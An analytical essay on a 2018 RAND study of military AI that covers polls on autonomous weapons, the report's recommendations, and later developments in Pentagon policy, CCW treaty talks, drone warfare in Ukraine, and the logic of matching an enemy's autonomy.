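Public opinion may matter legally as well as politically. Under the Martens Clause of 1899, where no treaty applies, people in war remain protected by principles that include "the dictates of public conscience". Some campaigners argue that the clause already forbids autonomous weapons because the public opposes them. There was little evidence of what the public thought. In a 2013 survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, 55 percent of Americans opposed such weapons. Michael Horowitz found in 2016 that support rose when people feared that other countries were developing them.

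Morgan and colleagues put 26 questions to about 2,500 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. These were some of the answers, with the rest neither agreeing nor disagreeing:

| Statement | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| The US should keep investing in AI for military use | 63% | 16% |
| The US should work with other countries to ban autonomous weapons | 53% | 22% |
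| Missiles may find and destroy targets without human authorization | 17% | nearly 70% |
| Autonomous drones may attack enemy combatants | 45% | 33% |
| US forces may use autonomous weapons to avoid losing a battle when the enemy is not using them | 40% | 36% |
| US forces may use them to avoid losing when the enemy is using them | 67% | 13% |
| A computer program may analyze data to locate enemy targets | 87% | 6% |

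Respondents were more comfortable with drones that attacked other drones than with drones that attacked people. They also had few objections to software that advises commanders. They objected most to the use of AI to make fake videos of foreign leaders, which 76 percent rejected. Slightly fewer, 72 percent, objected to autonomous missiles attacking targets near civilians.

Some of these majorities must overlap. If everyone answered every question, at least 16 percent of respondents wanted both a ban on autonomous weapons and more investment in military AI. At least a third objected to missiles that attack without authorization but would accept autonomous weapons in a losing battle against an enemy that had them. These views can be consistent, because military AI includes a lot besides autonomous weapons, and someone who would prefer that neither side had such weapons may still not want their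 own side to be the only one without them.

The two questions about losing a battle are the most useful for understanding escalation, Morgan's older subject. Support was 27 points higher when the enemy was already using autonomous weapons. The authors take this to show that once one side crosses a threshold, the other feels justified in crossing it too. They suggest that wars will be prone to escalate if both sides have these weapons, assuming that people in other countries would react as Americans did. A survey in one country is weak support for that assumption, and people's answers about an imaginary battle may not predict what their leaders would do in a real one.

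The sample is another problem, because people on Mechanical Turk choose to take part and tend to be younger and more liberal than Americans as a whole. The survey's 2 percent margin of error does not account for this. Democrats in the survey supported a ban more than Republicans did, so the 53 percent figure may be too high. People also tend to agree with statements they are shown, which could have raised support for both the ban and the investment. Still, Carpenter's survey also found 53 percent in favor of a treaty, in that case one requiring human involvement in decisions to kill.

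Polls from the same period suggest that Americans were not unusually opposed to autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2019) reported that 61 percent of respondents in an international Ipsos poll, commissioned by a campaign for a ban, opposed fully autonomous weapons, up from 56 percent in a similar poll two years earlier. Amnesty International USA reported opposition of 60 percent in China, 59 percent in Russia and 52 percent in the United States. If these figures are roughly right, public opinion differed less among the three countries than the pressure on their governments to respond to it.

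### Polls from 2025 and 2026

Later polls have mostly found the same pattern. CISSM's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from a research center at the University of Maryland, reported a bipartisan majority for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) covered a Gallup poll in which 48 percent of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39 percent supported it. Opinion changed when people believed another country was developing such weapons, much as it had in the 2018 questions about losing a battle.

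Poll answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a February 2026 poll of 1,976 US adults, the technology think tank ITIF found that 79 percent wanted a human to make the final decision before any use of lethal force. But almost half supported research on AI-controlled weapons without deployment, and another 21 percent favored deploying them (ITIF, *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits*, 2026).

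The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), for which Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including the United States and China but not Russia. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Americans gave an average of 5.22 to analyzing satellite images, 4.85 to identifying targets for air strikes, and 4.31 to a defense system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defense system was the least popular use in all nine countries.

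The Americans' average rating for the defensive system was slightly above the middle of the scale, yet they gave an average of 6.05 out of 7 to the statement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. The system's rating was probably higher because the question described it as defensive. More than a fifth of the Americans gave it no rating, so many people may not have a settled view.

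People who worry about AI in general were slightly more supportive of its military use, although Jungherr and colleagues had expected them to be less supportive. Perhaps they think their country should not leave a dangerous technology to its enemies, or perhaps they take AI more seriously than other people do. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

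## The report's recommendations and events since 2018

Morgan and colleagues ended their study with advice for the Air Force and the Pentagon. They argued that staying out of a competition in which rivals are developing dangerous capabilities would "cede the field", and that the United States should lead in military AI while taking precautions against the risks. They made six recommendations:

1. Prepare forces for a world in which AI is prominent in every kind of warfare. Officers should learn when to be in, on or out of the loop, and operators should train in realistic conditions so that they trust their systems neither too much nor too little.
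2. Find out what worries technologists, companies and the public about military AI, and take those worries seriously.
3. Tell the public what the military is doing to limit the risks.
4. Follow the CCW talks, partly because Chinese and Russian position papers give clues about weapons those governments rarely discuss.
5. Develop military AI with allies and agree on compatible policies.
6. Explore confidence-building measures with China and Russia. These are steps short of a treaty, such as common standards for safety and testing, that lower mistrust.

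Morgan and his coauthors also recommended that the United States design autonomous weapons to run semiautonomously, with a person authorizing each use of lethal force. They wrote that some should also be able to run under supervision or with full autonomy, "as the tactical situation requires". If an adversary begins using fully autonomous weapons, American forces should be able to match it within the law of armed conflict. Every weapon should have failsafe controls that let commanders intervene promptly.

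It is hard to see how a fully autonomous weapon could have such controls, since full autonomy means nobody can intervene in the engagement. Perhaps the authors meant controls that work between engagements, or whenever the radio link is up.

Enough has happened since the Air Force received this advice in 2018 to check some of it.

### Trust between the Pentagon and technology companies

Project Maven is a Pentagon program that uses AI to pick out people and objects in drone video. In 2018, Google decided to withdraw from the program after its employees protested. Morgan and his coauthors saw this as a sign of a "deficit of trust". They recommended that the Pentagon survey the public regularly, talk to its critics, and be more open about how it tests weapons.

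The Pentagon did some of what the report recommended. In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, an independent panel that advises the department, proposed AI principles after holding public listening sessions. David Danks, one of the experts RAND had interviewed, headed a department at Carnegie Mellon when the board held a session there. He recalled "a real openness" to the idea that the military did not have all the answers, according to Undark's *The Military's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence*. The Pentagon adopted its principles in 2020. One of them requires that people be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, much like the override controls in the RAND study.

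Google had also promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in February 2025. Its executives cited global competition for leadership in AI, which is close to the report's reason for developing military AI. Because they cited competition, the change is weak evidence that the Pentagon's outreach worked.

Anthropic was already supplying its AI models to the military when its dispute with the Pentagon arose in early 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were too unreliable to run such weapons, but he did not rule them out forever. The Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

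More public outreach would probably not have prevented this dispute, because the government and the supplier could have agreed about the dangers and still disagreed about which of them should set the limits. Morgan and his coauthors focused mainly on reassuring companies, which made more sense when a company was deciding whether to work on one project. A company that licenses a general-purpose model can set conditions on everything the military does with it.

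The 2018 report advised officials to emphasize publicly that the military was concentrating on defensive systems and data analysis, "rather than on so-called killer robots". In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the 12th combatant command, one of the headquarters that run American military operations (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). It was still taking shape in early December, when *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described the next steps. The command's name makes the 2018 message difficult to repeat, although it does not show how much control people will have over the command's weapons.

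### Treaty talks

Morgan and colleagues predicted that states would not agree to ban or regulate autonomous weapons "anytime soon". At the time, twenty-six states supported a ban, most of them developing countries without advanced AI industries. The authors thought a treaty would need the consent of the major military powers, which saw value in the technology.

Support for a treaty has grown since. The advocacy group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor midway through the CCW's review conference in November 2026 (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the United States has become less willing to support even nonbinding resolutions. In 2023 it voted for the first UN resolution on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly's disarmament committee (*Large majority against killer robots*, 2023), while Russia was among the opponents, according to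 Computer Weekly. In 2025 the United States voted against a resolution on the same subject in the full Assembly (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025).

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disarmament committee, 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | For | Abstained | Against |
| Full General Assembly, 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against | Abstained | Against |

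The first text called for urgent attention to the problem, while the second asked CCW members to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". The United States may have changed its vote because of this difference or because it had a new government by then.

The CCW works by consensus, so any one of its 128 member states can block a decision. At the 2026 conference, Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and the United States then proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reports that Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, and that delegates negotiated informally to get around its veto. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had wanted to start negotiating rules at once.

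The conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a significant achievement. Campaigners were much less impressed, and one called it a "nothing burger".

The prediction was right, largely for the reason given in the report, though the consensus rule made it a fairly safe one. Countries other than the United States and its rivals also resisted binding rules. According to Stanciuc, European diplomats named Britain, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and Israel.

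Supporters of a ban could negotiate elsewhere, such as in the UN General Assembly, which does not need consensus. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) describes the Assembly's 2024 resolution, which set up consultations open to every UN member. States used a similar route to negotiate the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which had 74 parties by October 2025, but none of them has nuclear weapons. A ban on autonomous weapons without the major military powers might make such weapons less acceptable, but it would not bind the three countries in the RAND study.

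### Agreements with rivals

The authors were more hopeful about confidence-building measures. They reasoned that even a government with few humanitarian scruples does not want weapons that malfunction or that an enemy can hack. They thought China and Russia might worry about these risks even more than some other countries, because their leaders prefer centralized control.

In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States that endorse it make a commitment, which is not legally binding, to review whether their weapons are lawful, test them, train operators to avoid automation bias, and keep the ability to shut down a system that does not work as intended. More than 50 states had joined by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not, so the declaration did more to advance the report's recommendation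 about allies than the one about rivals.

The United States and China reached one understanding in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the kind of common interest the RAND team had hoped to find, but the statement had no means of verification and covered only that decision. Neither leader promised to refrain from using AI to find the other's missile launchers, which the team had described as a danger to nuclear deterrence. People who are in control can also act on bad information. In 1983, Stanislav Petrov was in charge of his post, and the danger came from a false warning on his screen.

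In 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. According to the United Nations, the resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, and the United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it. Their votes do not show that they want machines to launch missiles, since the United States, Britain and France had committed in 2022 to keeping people in control of such decisions, and the resolution also included the goal of eliminating nuclear weapons. But a general promise of human control will probably be hard to turn into a detailed agreement if these governments object to wording they did not choose.

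### Human control in policy and in Ukraine

Morgan and colleagues called the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons the world's most advanced public policy on the subject. The Pentagon reissued it in January 2023 and kept its standard of "appropriate" human judgment. The directive does not require a person in the loop or ban fully autonomous weapons. Senior officials must review many new autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, but some are exempt, such as some supervised weapons that defend bases and ships. Morgan and colleagues advised stricter control than the directive requires, with a person authorizing each attack in most cases.

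People still disagree about which weapons count as autonomous. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued that the Pentagon should update its definitions as it puts more AI into weapons.

Drones in Ukraine show why this is difficult. Jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot near the end of an attack, so developers have fitted some drones with software that locks onto a target the pilot has chosen, such as a vehicle, and steers the drone the rest of the way. These drones are semiautonomous because a person chose the target, but if the link is gone, nobody can call off the attack when a civilian comes too close.

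There is less evidence of drones that choose their own targets. Activists say that such drones have attacked in a few places, but nobody has deployed them widely, ABC News reported. NPR reported that people still controlled the semiautonomous drones killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza. The UN attributed 80 percent of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026 to drones. Keeping a person in control does not protect civilians if that person is careless or means to kill them.

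### When to match an enemy's autonomy

The drones in Ukraine also show a problem with the matching rule, which makes an enemy's use of full autonomy a reason to change American behavior. An American commander who sees enemy drones strike through heavy jamming may not be able to tell whether a pilot chose the targets. Morgan and his coauthors included the rule even though they knew that outsiders cannot see a weapon's software setting.

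A weapon's very fast reactions suggest that no person approved each shot, but a person could still be supervising. A captured weapon shows what its software can do, though perhaps not which mode the enemy was using. Intercepted orders would be better evidence, but they may arrive too late to help in the battle.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a commander thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the enemy has switched to full autonomy. The enemy's drones then keep striking despite jamming. The commander would expect this 90 percent of the time if the drones were fully autonomous and 30 percent of the time if a pilot were still choosing the targets. The chance of full autonomy therefore rises only to 25 percent. A commander who switched to full autonomy to match the enemy would have a three in four chance of being the first to do so.

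The mistake could then become self-fulfilling, because an enemy with a similar rule would see that American weapons really were fully autonomous and switch its own to full autonomy. The rule does not provide for returning to human authorization afterward.

There is nevertheless a good military case for matching an enemy whose weapons fire without waiting for human permission. In the vignette about robotic vehicles, the American side took losses while waiting for permission to fire, which no commander wants, and the RAND survey suggests that the public would accept a matching response. The ability to match an enemy might also deter it from going first, because its advantage would not last long.

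This kind of restraint has a precedent. Many states that joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol against poison gas reserved the right to retaliate with it. Germany and the Western Allies did not use gas against each other in battle during the Second World War, probably in part because they feared retaliation. Italy used gas in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China, against forces that could not retaliate in kind. This history supports the military case, but a gas attack is much easier to recognize than a software setting.

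Advocates of arms control see the preparations as a problem even if nobody ever applies the rule. The United States could not match an enemy quickly unless it had built and tested fully autonomous weapons beforehand. A rival that saw this could not be sure the United States would wait, and would have a reason to build its own. Morgan and colleagues recognized the danger of an arms race but thought falling behind was worse.

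The report's recommendations also leave the United States free to use fully autonomous weapons first, because they permit full autonomy where the tactical situation requires it, whatever the enemy is doing. To promise not to use such weapons first, a government would have to give up that permission.

Morgan and his coauthors suggested that commanders could delegate the authority to change the degree of human control to lower levels as a battle developed. That makes sense for a ship under missile attack, but less so for a decision that the enemy may treat as a major escalation, because the officer on the spot may know little about the enemy's thresholds for escalation.

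A narrower rule might keep much of the military benefit. American forces could respond to the suspected use of autonomous weapons with autonomous defenses that attack only incoming weapons, and senior leaders would decide on any wider use. This would reduce the risk of escalation if the suspicion was wrong. It would not help a force that needed to attack despite jamming, and that need creates much of the pressure for autonomy.

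### The "ethics gap"

The authors wanted American forces to be ready to match an enemy, partly because they expected the enemy's government to have fewer scruples. In the summary, they assert that China and Russia "do not appear to have the same ethical concerns as the United States". They soften this in the last chapter, granting that both countries have acknowledged ethical concerns, though Russia gives them low priority and China's proposed ban is narrow.

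Soon after the team delivered its findings, Boudreaux (2019), one of the report's authors, published a commentary titled *Does the U.S. Face an AI Ethics Gap?* It compared worries about an AI arms race with the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American leaders feared that the Soviet Union had moved ahead in missiles. Boudreaux used "ethics gap" to mean a situation in which the United States faces a higher ethical hurdle than its adversaries when it develops and uses military AI, and could be at a competitive disadvantage as a result.

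The comparison between an ethics gap and the missile gap is a useful warning, because the missile gap turned out not to exist. American leaders had relied on poor information about Soviet forces, and better intelligence in 1961 showed that the United States was ahead. An ethics gap would be harder to measure than a missile gap, but it should still be possible to name a weapon that a rival has and the United States gave up for ethical reasons.

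Asked by the Air Force about ethical limits, the RAND team answered that it "did not uncover specific exploitable weaknesses" in the United States, Russia or China. Russia and China may well have fewer ethical concerns, but that does not mean American concerns have put the United States at a military disadvantage. Evidence of such a disadvantage could be secret, and the team acknowledged that its answer might change as the technology developed.

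Boudreaux later emphasized a different reason for caution, telling Undark in 2023 that military AI systems were "brittle and unreliable." Unreliable weapons are a problem for the military that owns them, regardless of its rivals' views on ethics. He also said the United States needed to demonstrate its commitment to using military AI responsibly.

If an ethics gap exists, it may be more between companies than between governments. Morgan and his coauthors thought that private firms in China and Russia might respond more readily to military demands than American firms would. Google's withdrawal from Maven and Anthropic's restrictions fit that view, though other American companies were willing to do such work. The Pentagon would lose more from a company's refusal if no competitor had an equally good model.
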